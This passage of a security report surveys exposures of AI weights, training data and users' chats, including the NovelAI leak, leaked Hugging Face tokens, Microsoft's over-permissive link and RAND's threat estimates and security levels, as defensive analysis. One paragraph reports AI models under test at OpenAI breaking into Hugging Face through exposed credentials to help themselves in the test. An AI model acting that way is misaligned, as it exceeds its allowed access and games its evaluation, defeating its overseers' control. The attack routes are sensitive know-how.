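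The approved software can still expose the weights. The fingerprint confirms which program is running but not whether that program has flaws. If a bug lets an outsider run commands inside the isolated area, those commands can read the weights just as the program does. Some approved programs may also have a legitimate function for saving or exporting a model, and a thief who could call that function would not need the key.

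Control of the approved list is then as valuable as the key. UNC6426 got into its victim's AWS account through a role meant for installing software. At a lab with verified machines, a group with similar access might add its own program to the list, and the key service would release the key to that program. Requiring several people to approve each change would make this much harder.

That is practical for servers that answer users, since they run the same software for days or weeks. But researchers change their code constantly, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If they need approval many times a day, the reviewers will probably start approving without looking, or the lab will exempt research machines. Only ordinary credentials would then protect the readable checkpoints on the exempt machines.

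The signed reports are also only as reliable as the hardware. Someone who extracted the secret from one chip could sign a false report and pass off an ordinary computer as a verified one. This would normally take physical access and considerable skill, so most of the thieves in these cases could not do it, but an intelligence service with someone inside a data centre perhaps could.

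## What AI developers have already exposed

In October 2022, somebody leaked the weights and source code of NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures. NovelAI is one of the few companies publicly known to have lost secret weights. In most other known exposures at AI companies, a researcher found an open database or a working key and told the owner. A thief could have reached private models in some of these cases, and training data, customers' conversations or further credentials in others, though nobody has shown that one did.

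### The NovelAI leak

The evidence for the NovelAI leak comes mainly from the company's efforts to remove the copies. GitHub (2022) published a takedown notice from late November in which Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's page linked to downloads of the leaked software and included code copied from one of Anlatan's private repositories. The notice lists 23 more copies of the page under other users' names. Anlatan also complained about leaked checkpoint files on Google Drive, according to a Hugging Face forum thread that quotes the complaint (*anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*).

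Anlatan swore to the GitHub notice under penalty of perjury, and a company has little reason to pretend that its main product has leaked. The case is good evidence that people want stolen weights and will share them. But neither complaint explains how the files got out. The thief may have used a stolen credential, a bad setting, or a flaw in NovelAI's software.

It also shows how hard it is to remove leaked weights from circulation. About eight weeks after the leak, Anlatan was still finding pages with new copies. Several had "lowvram" in their names, which suggests that someone had adapted the software for home computers with little graphics memory. Far fewer people could run a stolen copy of one of today's largest models, since that takes expensive machines, but a rival company or a government could.

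### Private models behind leaked tokens

In 2025, the security company Wiz looked for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* says that 65% of them had leaked working secrets on GitHub. SecurityWeek notes that this percentage covers only companies with a GitHub presence. All but a few had one, so about 30 companies had leaked working secrets.

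Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do. It looked through old versions of code, logs from automated jobs and deleted copies of repositories, some of which remain readable on GitHub. It also searched the personal pages of people who seemed to work for each company, and looked for kinds of key that common scanners miss, such as those for newer AI services. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Its security team could easily have missed the leak, because finding it would have meant searching pages the company doesn't control.

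The 65% includes any company with at least one working secret, whatever the secret gave access to. Wiz found a key to ElevenLabs' own synthetic voice service in a settings file. It also found keys belonging to LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, that gave access to the organisation's monitoring platform and could be used to list its members. Such keys are useful to an attacker, but nothing in Wiz's description suggests that either company's keys gave access to model weights.

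The most serious case was at a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. A Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found several employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs, and says these keys exposed the training data for many private models.

One token therefore gave access to a large collection of private weights, though Wiz does not say what the models were. Many of the 1,000 private models on the hosting site were probably experiments or small variants, and the company may have stored its most valuable model elsewhere. The number is better evidence of how much one token could read than of how valuable the models were. An employee who needed only ten of those models could have done the same work with a token limited to those ten.

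An earlier search across the whole site found the same problem. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens in public code. His team at the security company Lasso sent each token to Hugging Face with a request that identifies the owner, then listed what the owner could access. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 10,000 private models and about 2,500 datasets.

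Lanyado's team downloaded at least one of these models, a private one belonging to Microsoft. Hugging Face had retired an older type of token that belonged to an organisation rather than a person, but it enforced this partly in software that customers run on their own computers. The researchers made a small change to that software and found that Hugging Face's servers still accepted the old tokens for reading. Lanyado doesn't describe the model, which may have been unimportant, but a leaked token was enough to copy its private weights.

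Lanyado found that 655 users' tokens also had write permission, which allowed changes to files, and 77 of these could write to an organisation's repositories. The affected organisations included those behind the language models Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia. The models' weights were already available to download, so an attacker would have gained little by copying them, but could have replaced them with altered versions for others to download. The researchers proved they had write access by creating an empty repository called "test" under Meta's name. They could also write to 14 popular datasets, which would have let them tamper with other people's training data.

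Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day they heard from Lasso. Hugging Face stopped accepting the older tokens and said all the exposed ones had been cancelled, according to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*.

### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how a link that the researchers published on purpose gave strangers control of a storage account for almost three years. The link was on a GitHub page offering free image-recognition models, which visitors downloaded from the account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a *shared access signature* (SAS) token, Azure's version of the signed links that S3 users can create for private files.

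Whoever creates a SAS link chooses which files it covers, what visitors can do with them and when it expires. This one covered the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of Microsoft's private data, and let visitors change and delete files as well as read them.

Wiz found that the private data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. The Stack reported that a small sample contained credentials for Azure, Slack and several other services, including keys to other Azure storage accounts. A thief could have tried using these credentials to get into those accounts and services.

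Microsoft (2023) described less damage, saying that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, and that all the information came from two former employees and their workstations. Both accounts could be accurate if the keys in the backups no longer worked by 2023, but Microsoft didn't say whether it had checked this. Neither company mentioned unreleased models, but 38 terabytes is a lot for two people's documents and messages, and workstation backups in an AI research account could well contain datasets or checkpoints.

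The models on offer were public, so the greater danger to them was tampering. According to Wiz, the model files were in a format that can run code when loaded. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in them, and people who trusted Microsoft's page would have run it on their own machines.

The history of the link shows how a good safeguard can fail:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The link appears on GitHub, due to expire on 5 October 2021 |
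| 6 October 2021 | Its expiry date changes to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables it |
| 18 September 2023 | Both companies' accounts become public |

The expiry date would have limited the exposure to about 15 months. But when the link expired, visitors could no longer download the models, and the next day somebody extended it by 30 years. Azure's advice is to keep such links valid for an hour or less. That works for a program that can request a new link each time but not for a public web page, so the researchers were using the wrong tool for publishing the models.

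Microsoft's administrators had little chance of noticing. The storage account was private, and its settings showed nothing unusual. A user creates this kind of link on their own computer by signing it with the account's key, and Azure keeps no record of it. An administrator can cancel the link only by replacing the key, which also breaks every other link signed with that key.

Microsoft's system for finding leaked credentials in its public code detected this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft has fixed the cause and now looks for links with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything meant for outsiders, which is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake. With a separate account, even a link with full control would have exposed only the public models, although an attacker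 could still have altered them.

### Training data on open servers

Suppliers and tools can expose training data too. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* (2024) reports that Veritone, which sells AI services to the US government, left two databases open on Microsoft's government cloud. The security company UpGuard found them in late March 2024, and Veritone closed them within about a week. The databases contained AI training data, employee credentials, system logs and data from clients including the Department of Homeland Security.

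UpGuard counted about 1.6 billion documents in roughly 550 gigabytes, an average of about 340 bytes each. Most must therefore have been log lines or other short records, which makes the count a poor guide to the amount of training data. Axios doesn't give that amount separately.

UpGuard's vice president of research, Greg Pollock, said that a misconfiguration was the likely cause. The database software, Elasticsearch, did not require a login by default, and some customers didn't know how to set one up. The government cloud had its own access requirements, but strangers could still reach the data. Pollock also warned that an attacker could change training data in a database like this. If the owner didn't notice, the altered records would be used to train the next model. Data theft might leave traces in the download logs, but a few changed records among 1.6 billion would be very hard to find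 later.

Training tools are another source of exposure, because developers use them to store results and examine data. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that Charan Akiri, a security engineer at Reddit, found thousands of machine-learning tools open to anyone on the internet, some of them at large technology companies. He said such tools can expose models, training datasets and raw data, but that doesn't mean every tool he found exposed a model.

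### Users' conversations

Some AI companies have left their users' chats and uploaded files open to strangers. In January 2025, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was becoming famous for its R1 model, Wiz checked what the company had left open to the internet. It found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, but two led to a database that anyone could use without a password. Wiz said in Fortune (2025) that the search had taken minutes.

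The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys, and details of DeepSeek's internal services and folders. A visitor could run any database command, including those that change or delete records. Depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database, a visitor might also have been able to read other files on the server.

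Wiz listed what was in the database but did not try to read other files, so it is unclear how far an attacker could have gone. Wiz didn't report finding any weights. DeepSeek gives away the weights of R1, so no one needed to steal those, but the keys in the logs might have given access to something more valuable, such as storage for unreleased models. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

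The Hong Kong service 302.ai, which sells access to models from many developers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, was much slower to respond. On 2 August 2026, Cybernews researchers found that anyone could read one of its Azure buckets. They notified the company on 11 August, and the bucket was closed on 8 September.

According to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*, the bucket held 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio made up nearly all of it. There was much less text, but it was probably more sensitive. It included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and more than 26,000 archives containing conversations and the files users had uploaded. Some of this material came from other businesses, such as a sex doll maker that used the service for customer support.

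A breach at a reseller like 302.ai can expose what people typed into the models it offers, and the models' developers can do nothing to prevent it. It can't expose the models' weights, because the reseller passes requests to the companies that run the models and doesn't need the weights itself.

WotNot, which provides chatbots for other businesses, gave an unusually clear explanation of how its storage bucket became public. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* quotes the company as saying that it had changed the bucket's policy for a "specific use case" and had not properly checked who could then read the files, which included identity documents and medical records. WotNot said that it gives its larger customers private storage. That is a poor defence, because passports are just as sensitive when they are collected by a business on the free plan.

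### Source code and borrowed access

Two incidents at Anthropic attracted a lot of attention in 2026, but neither is known to have exposed weights. In one, the company accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. TechRadar's *'The irony is rich'* put the leak at more than half a million lines of code. Anthropic said the leak was caused by a packaging mistake, not a security breach, and exposed no user data.

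wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on a personal blog, gives a more detailed account. A file in the release pointed to an archive of the full source code in one of Anthropic's own buckets. If this is right, there were two mistakes, since the bucket must also have let strangers download the archive. Users made more than 41,500 copies on GitHub, according to the blog, and GitHub disabled over 8,100 repositories after Anthropic complained.

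In the other incident, Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. News coverage called the incident a leak, but the outsiders had reportedly gained use of the model, as in LLMjacking, which Anthropic could end by cutting off their access.

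In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, apparently for information that would help them in the test. They had first used a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and they used publicly exposed credentials on other services, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The open test environment and the exposed credentials were ordinary customer-side weaknesses, although Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

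### What strangers could reach, and what they took

| Case | Route | Within reach | Known to have been taken | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Not public | Weights and source code | Both, then shared widely | Anlatan, in notices quoted by GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Unnamed Forbes AI 50 company, 2025 | Tokens and keys on GitHub | About 1,000 private models; training data | No theft reported | Wiz |
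| Hugging Face users, 2023 | 1,681 tokens in public code | Over 10,000 private models; about 2,500 datasets; control of some public models | One private Microsoft model, by the researchers | Lanyado |
| Microsoft, 2020 to 2023 | Sharing link with too many permissions | Workstation backups, passwords and keys; control of public models | No theft reported | Wiz; Microsoft |
| Veritone, 2024 | Two open databases | Training data, client data and credentials | No theft reported | UpGuard, in Axios |
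| DeepSeek, 2025 | Open database | Chats, secret keys and internal details | No theft reported | Wiz |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Public bucket | Users' chats and files | No evidence of theft | Cybernews |
| WotNot | Public bucket | Customers' files | No theft reported | Malwarebytes |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Packaging error and, reportedly, a readable bucket | Source code | Source code, copied widely | Anthropic, in TechRadar; wshoffner.dev |
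| Modal customer, 2026 | Open interface | A test environment that would run anyone's code | Use of the environment for further attacks | Modal, in Claims Journal |

Credentials appear in the table more often than weights do, and they make the other entries hard to interpret. In a case that exposed only logs and keys, the keys may have given access to a model, but someone would have had to try them to find out.

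### Why so few thefts of weights are known

Researchers who find an exposure usually stop once they have shown that they could get in, for ethical reasons and sometimes because the owner's rules require it. Trend Micro quotes a warning from Microsoft's bug bounty programme that using a found credential to access somebody else's data breaks the programme's rules. Researchers are supposed to report a suspicious link without opening it. This protects the people whose data is behind the link, but it also means that public reports describe the way in much better than what an intruder could have reached. Lanyado's team went further than most and obtained a private model.

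Researchers also can't see who accessed the data before them, so Cybernews's lack of evidence of malicious downloads at 302.ai is weak reassurance. The owner may not know either, because Azure records who used a sharing link only if the customer has turned on logging for that storage account. Wiz warns that this logging can be expensive for busy accounts. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft says whether anyone else used the link to the 38 terabytes during the three years it was public.

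Some companies may not be searching their logs for signs of a careful thief. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the Forbes AI 50 companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply, and a company with nobody to answer a security warning probably has nobody doing that search.

A company that discovers a theft of weights may have no duty to tell the public. Most breach notification laws cover personal details, so Capital One and Ticketmaster had to notify the people whose details were in the stolen files. Weights are usually trade secrets, and a company that lost only weights might have no customers to notify. The law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) says that many companies' most valuable assets, such as training pipelines and private datasets, do not fully appear on their balance sheets. If so, the loss of one might not appear in the accounts either. The company would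 also have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm investors and encourage other thieves.

The lack of known thefts of leading labs' weights is reasonable evidence that criminals seeking money or attention haven't often copied them. Such criminals tend to reveal themselves. The Snowflake thieves demanded ransoms and advertised their data, and people shared NovelAI's weights openly. If many such criminals had copied leading labs' weights, some would probably have tried to sell or publish them. The lack of known cases is very weak evidence about competitors or intelligence services, which could use stolen weights privately and would have reason to keep the theft secret.

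## Expert threat models and the labs' own security plans

Published cases reveal little about the theft of a lab's weights by an intelligence service. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, asked 32 experts about it instead. Its 2024 report estimates how likely attackers of different strengths are to get closer to stealing a lab's weights, and describes five levels of protection. It also counts at least one leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

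### How RAND reached its estimates

Of the 32 experts, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies and another four had worked for one. The rest came from government, the security industry and research on insider threats. The current and former AI company staff knew how labs handle weights in practice, but many of them worked for the companies that would have to pay for better protection. Dan Lahav, one of RAND's co-authors, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Such companies benefit when labs spend more on security.

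RAND listed 38 *attack vectors*, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from stolen passwords to bribery and a military takeover of the data centre. A vector made the list if RAND found that somebody had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts said they knew of secret examples.

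RAND also defined five classes of attacker by the effort behind a single operation, calling them OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity").

| Class | Effort behind one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but good access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
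| OC4 | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. According to RAND, a score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises that limit by 20 percentage points. The assumed victim is an average technology company with basic protections. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, so a score of 5 does not mean that four out of five attempts on a real lab would end in theft.

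These scores are opinions, not frequencies. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of what the experts said, because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. So if nobody objected to a score, the experts may have agreed with it or may not have considered it closely.

### Exposed credentials, wrong settings and forgotten copies

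Eight of the 38 vectors closely match the cloud breaches of recent years.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Expanding access after getting in | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Wrong settings, or a policy nobody applied | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
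| Extra, less secure copies | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Less secure ways to log in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Services and equipment from suppliers | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Outside code built into the company's own | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Suppliers with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |

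The experts thought that even an amateur had about a 50% chance of using an exposed credential to get closer to the weights. This fits the decoy experiments, in which strangers used keys within minutes of their appearing on GitHub, and the Snowflake thefts, in which criminals bought passwords that others had already stolen.

The score for wrong settings peaks at 40–60%, even for the most capable states. RAND does not explain this, but the score covers both whether the weakness exists and whether the attacker can exploit it, and more money helps an attacker search for a wrong setting but not create one. The score for extra copies exceeds 80% for intelligence agencies. The experts evidently thought that most ordinary companies had such copies and that a patient attacker would find them. RAND's examples include checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's forgotten temporary copy.

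RAND estimated that a criminal group has a 20–40% chance of succeeding against one chosen target through a supplier with access to information. That looks low next to the Qubole case, in which one thief used Qubole's credentials to enter the accounts of more than a dozen organisations. But the thief could take data from whichever customers the credentials reached, and many other companies were never at risk from that supplier. The experts also disagreed more about suppliers than about credentials and settings.

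The scores describe a single operation, so the total risk is higher if many attackers try. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of five succeeds. But attempts against the same lab are not independent, because they depend on the same weaknesses. For example, if a key is in public code, the first competent thief will probably use it, but if no key is exposed, more attempts to find one won't help.

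RAND marked some vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including password guessing and manipulating employees. It did not mark exposed credentials, but the incidents of 2026 suggest it should have. That year, an intruder's AI agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours, which would have taken a person much longer.

The estimates and the breach reports agree on misconfiguration partly because they draw on the same cases. RAND's examples of misconfiguration include Capital One's firewall, the 38 terabytes of data Microsoft exposed and ramimac's catalogue of AWS incidents. RAND also cites some wider evidence, such as a set of more than 20,000 American data breaches, over 11% of which involved an organisation unintentionally disclosing information itself.

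### Where the experts go beyond the breach reports

RAND's table gives nine vectors the minimum score for the three weaker classes of attacker and a higher score for at least one class of state attacker, though RAND gives the number as eight in its text. The nine include placing a spy among the lab's job applicants, evading guards, and reading signals that leak from electronic equipment. None of the eight customer-side vectors is among them, because RAND thought criminals could use those too. A state could therefore start with methods that criminals also use and save its rarer ones for a lab that had blocked those.

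The breach reports offer little evidence on whether states would need the rarer tools. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but it is a good reason to think known cases understate the threat from states.

RAND's experts also generally agreed that insiders were a major source of risk, and at least one court case involving an AI developer supports them. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, The Indian Express reported. An employee like this may already have permission to read the files, so a login check would not stop the theft.

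### What RAND's five levels require

Each of RAND's *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop most operations by the matching class of attacker. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, for example, and SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it, and RAND lists many more than these:

| Level | Where the weights are | Who can read them | Login and approval | Limits on data leaving |
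|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Inside the company, encrypted where practical | Relevant groups of employees | Password plus a text message or app | None specified |
| SL2 | Only on servers, with encryption keys in a key management system | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Hardware security key | A search for unauthorised copies, or a system that blocks them |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed places | People using restricted programs; at most 50 with direct access, on an isolated network | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Software limits on some kinds of access |
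| SL4 | Isolated machines with few connections | Programs that connect through special hardware | At least 24 hours to review changes | Hardware limits on every connection |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production | People under supervision | No way to recover a lost key | Most communication disabled in hardware |

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee must have with them to log in. RAND requires one at SL2 and above because attackers can trick people into giving away codes from text messages and apps. The employee must use the key each time they do something sensitive, or after a short gap such as 60 seconds, which would also make a stolen session less useful to an attacker. The key doesn't protect the machine identities that load weights onto servers.

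At SL3, the lab separates permission to use the weights from permission to copy them. RAND suggests a program that accepts text and returns only the model's answers, and another that lets researchers adjust a model without reading its files. Up to 20 people may copy the full weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These restrictions would be a large change for many researchers. RAND says popular software for finding faults in models, or for studying how they work, doesn't meet the standard because it gives the user all the weights.

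The higher levels are harder to reach on a standard cloud service. SL3 requires a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. For example, RAND says AWS's separate government cloud qualifies but ordinary AWS doesn't. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4, though a more specialised service might. SL4 also calls for confidential computing where available. When RAND published the report, it thought no one could reach SL5 yet.

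The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to use the weights. Some said a lab couldn't be secure unless it cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Given this disagreement, the SL3 limits of 100, 50 and 20 people (100 for running their own code under an output limit) are a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that they are safe.

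Some ordinary precautions conflict with these levels. A separate RAND list of controls recommends regular backups of the weights in secure locations. Every backup is another copy, so a lab that protects its backups poorly has created one of the weaknesses in RAND's table, even if its main storage is well protected.

### How a limit on outgoing data would work

A limit on outgoing data slows even a thief with valid credentials. In RAND's example, a server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND warns that the thief may not need the whole file, because a less precise version of the weights can still perform well and part of a model might also be dangerous. It advises labs to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data, which reduces the time to at most about 29 years.

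Researchers need more data than this, so RAND also suggests allowing up to 50 accounts one gigabyte each per month. A thief would need more than eight years to copy 100 gigabytes with one account, but only two months with all 50. Together, the accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the full terabyte, even though RAND suggests in the same passage keeping total output below 1% a year. A lab that followed the example would therefore need a limit on the total as well as on each account.

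At SL4 the limit applies to every connection, including those that carry answers to users, and the lab enforces it with hardware, such as cables that can't carry more data. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year. This is higher than the 1% at SL3, but an intruder can't avoid it by finding another way out of the same system or changing a setting.

The experts debated this control heatedly: some said it was extremely useful and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would do serious harm. They may have had different labs in mind. A limit is easy to apply to a server that returns text, but a lab that often moves models between data centres would need exceptions, which a thief could try to exploit. Settling the argument would require testing the limit on a working system, and RAND does not report such a test.

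### Code, notes, chat and training data

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, applies the same approach to the methods a lab uses to build its models. It lists 44 attack vectors and again has five levels of protection. It draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work, with 20 experts taking part.

These methods can be worth more than a single model, because a thief with enough chips and skilled staff can use them to build several. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. An important method may take only a few sentences to explain, so a limit on outgoing data offers little protection. The same idea may be in code on an engineer's laptop, in design notes, in chat messages and in several people's heads.

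The experts rated leaks through people and through weaknesses in the lab's own processes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. These ratings aren't comparable with the percentages from 2024. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale, so a high score may mean that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed.

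Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose *compartmentalisation* as the main defence, dividing information so that few people can see all of it. They expect this to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because it restricts conversations and documents. A lab may also choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as the fourth for weights and the second for methods.

Neither report covers raw training data. The 2024 report leaves it out partly because labs often collect it from public sources or buy it, so they don't have exclusive control over it. The 2026 report does cover methods for cleaning and selecting data. A thief who stole a lab's instructions for filtering public web pages might be able to rebuild much of the filtered dataset without copying it, but couldn't rebuild private conversations or licensed text this way.

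Training data, like weights, takes up a lot of space. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. Limits on outgoing data could therefore slow a thief. But many programs and researchers have to read the data directly, so a lab can't hide it behind a program that returns only answers. A thief who wants only a small part, such as customers' conversations, could also take it without exceeding the limit.

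### What the labs promise, and complaints from inside OpenAI

By the time RAND wrote its first report, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that tied stronger safety requirements to more capable models. RAND found that such policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. Even a detailed plan would not show that a control worked. For SL3, RAND wants labs to hire an elite outside team to test their security, give it employees' credentials and access to the code, and have it focus especially on the weights.

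In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees had worried for years about how much information was available internally. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

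OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Two people familiar with the matter said the company has put a senior executive in charge of securing its internal systems.

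Both accounts could be true. The complaints are mostly about code and research notes, which the second RAND report describes as hard to contain, while OpenAI's strongest denial is about weights. If the five people are right, wide access to the main repository conflicted with the compartmentalisation that RAND recommends from its second level up. OpenAI's reply doesn't address the risk that someone who can read the repository could use it to reach the weights, even if they are stored elsewhere. Code often contains access keys or shows which machine identity can load a model.

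The five people are unnamed, and any who raised concerns and felt ignored may remember mostly the company's failures. But some of what worried employees has since happened. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's Slack, although the company said the hacker had reached only channels open to all staff. In July 2026, according to the security company Hacktron AI, three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

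Hacktron's break-in comes closest to an outside test of the company's controls in these accounts. It suggests that an outsider could get from employees' accounts to the code. RAND rated this kind of expanding access over 80% likely for a criminal group. The break-in doesn't show whether the same outsider could have reached the weights.

Anthropic had a similar dispute in late October 2026, when a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. Neither side reported a theft of weights, but RAND's experts had warned that a lab's chat messages could reveal methods that would help a competitor build its own models.

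## Which routes would reach a lab's stored weights or training data

RAND's percentages describe an average technology company, and most of the published breaches hit banks, shops and phone companies. This section considers how the same methods would work against a hypothetical AI lab that keeps three storage buckets on AWS.

| Bucket | Identities that can read it | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500 | Researchers; programs that collect, filter and train on data; a supplier that labels it |
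| Checkpoints | 200 | Researchers; training and testing programs; a supplier that runs some of the training |
| Final weights | 20 | Servers that answer users; a program that releases new versions; a few administrators |

The numbers are invented, but the order follows from who needs each kind of file for work. Researchers use their own AWS accounts and log in with MFA. New buckets block public access, and the final weights are in a separate account with their own encryption key. An attacker therefore needs the lab, one of its employees or a supplier to make a mistake.

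Leading labs publish little about who can read which bucket, but the defaults in common tools suggest that some research systems are more open than this one. According to Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, the quick setup for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building AI models, used to create a role that could read and write every bucket in the account. Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines, also created a role with full access to every bucket. After Aqua reported the problem, AWS narrowed SageMaker's default and told customers to fix their existing roles. Ray's developers had not replied when Aqua published. At a lab that used either default and kept all three buckets in one account, any experiment could have read the final weights.

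Some AI developers also rent from *neoclouds*, smaller providers that specialise in AI chips. Separating the buckets can be harder there. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a Wiz comparison of six smaller clouds, most of them neoclouds. None had an equivalent of S3's block on public access, and only two offered logs of file reads. Only three let customers limit a key to reading or to particular buckets. At the other three, a key meant for checkpoints would presumably also give access to the final weights.

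Each verdict below has one of three labels. "Shown" means a thief or researcher has reached that kind of file at a real company by that route. "Inferred" means the method, or one very like it, worked against other files or in another setting. "Expert judgement" means no case fits well and the verdict rests mainly on RAND's estimates.

### A public bucket or sharing link

If someone at a lab makes a storage bucket public or creates a link that gives access to private files, a stranger who finds the bucket or link could read any weights or training data it exposes. This works only if the files can be read without separate permission to use an encryption key.

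S3's block on public access prevents someone from making a bucket public by mistake, and a customer-managed key would keep anonymous visitors from reading the files even if somebody removed the block. Neither stops people from reading files through a signed link, so the lab needs a separate account for anything it publishes, where a carelessly made link would expose only files meant for outsiders.

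A misconfigured storage bucket could expose a lab's training data and model checkpoints. The training data risk is inferred from Veritone, whose open databases held training data but were not buckets. The checkpoint risk is inferred from the Microsoft link that gave access to a whole research storage account. A researcher publishing an old model from the checkpoint bucket could likewise share a link to the whole bucket, exposing the unreleased models stored there.

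Experts judge direct exposure of the final-weights bucket unlikely, and nobody has an ordinary reason to share files from it. RAND's experts gave even an amateur a 20–40% chance of using a misconfiguration to get closer to the weights, but they assumed a company with basic protections. A forgotten copy of the weights elsewhere would not have the same protection as the bucket.

### A server tricked into giving up its role

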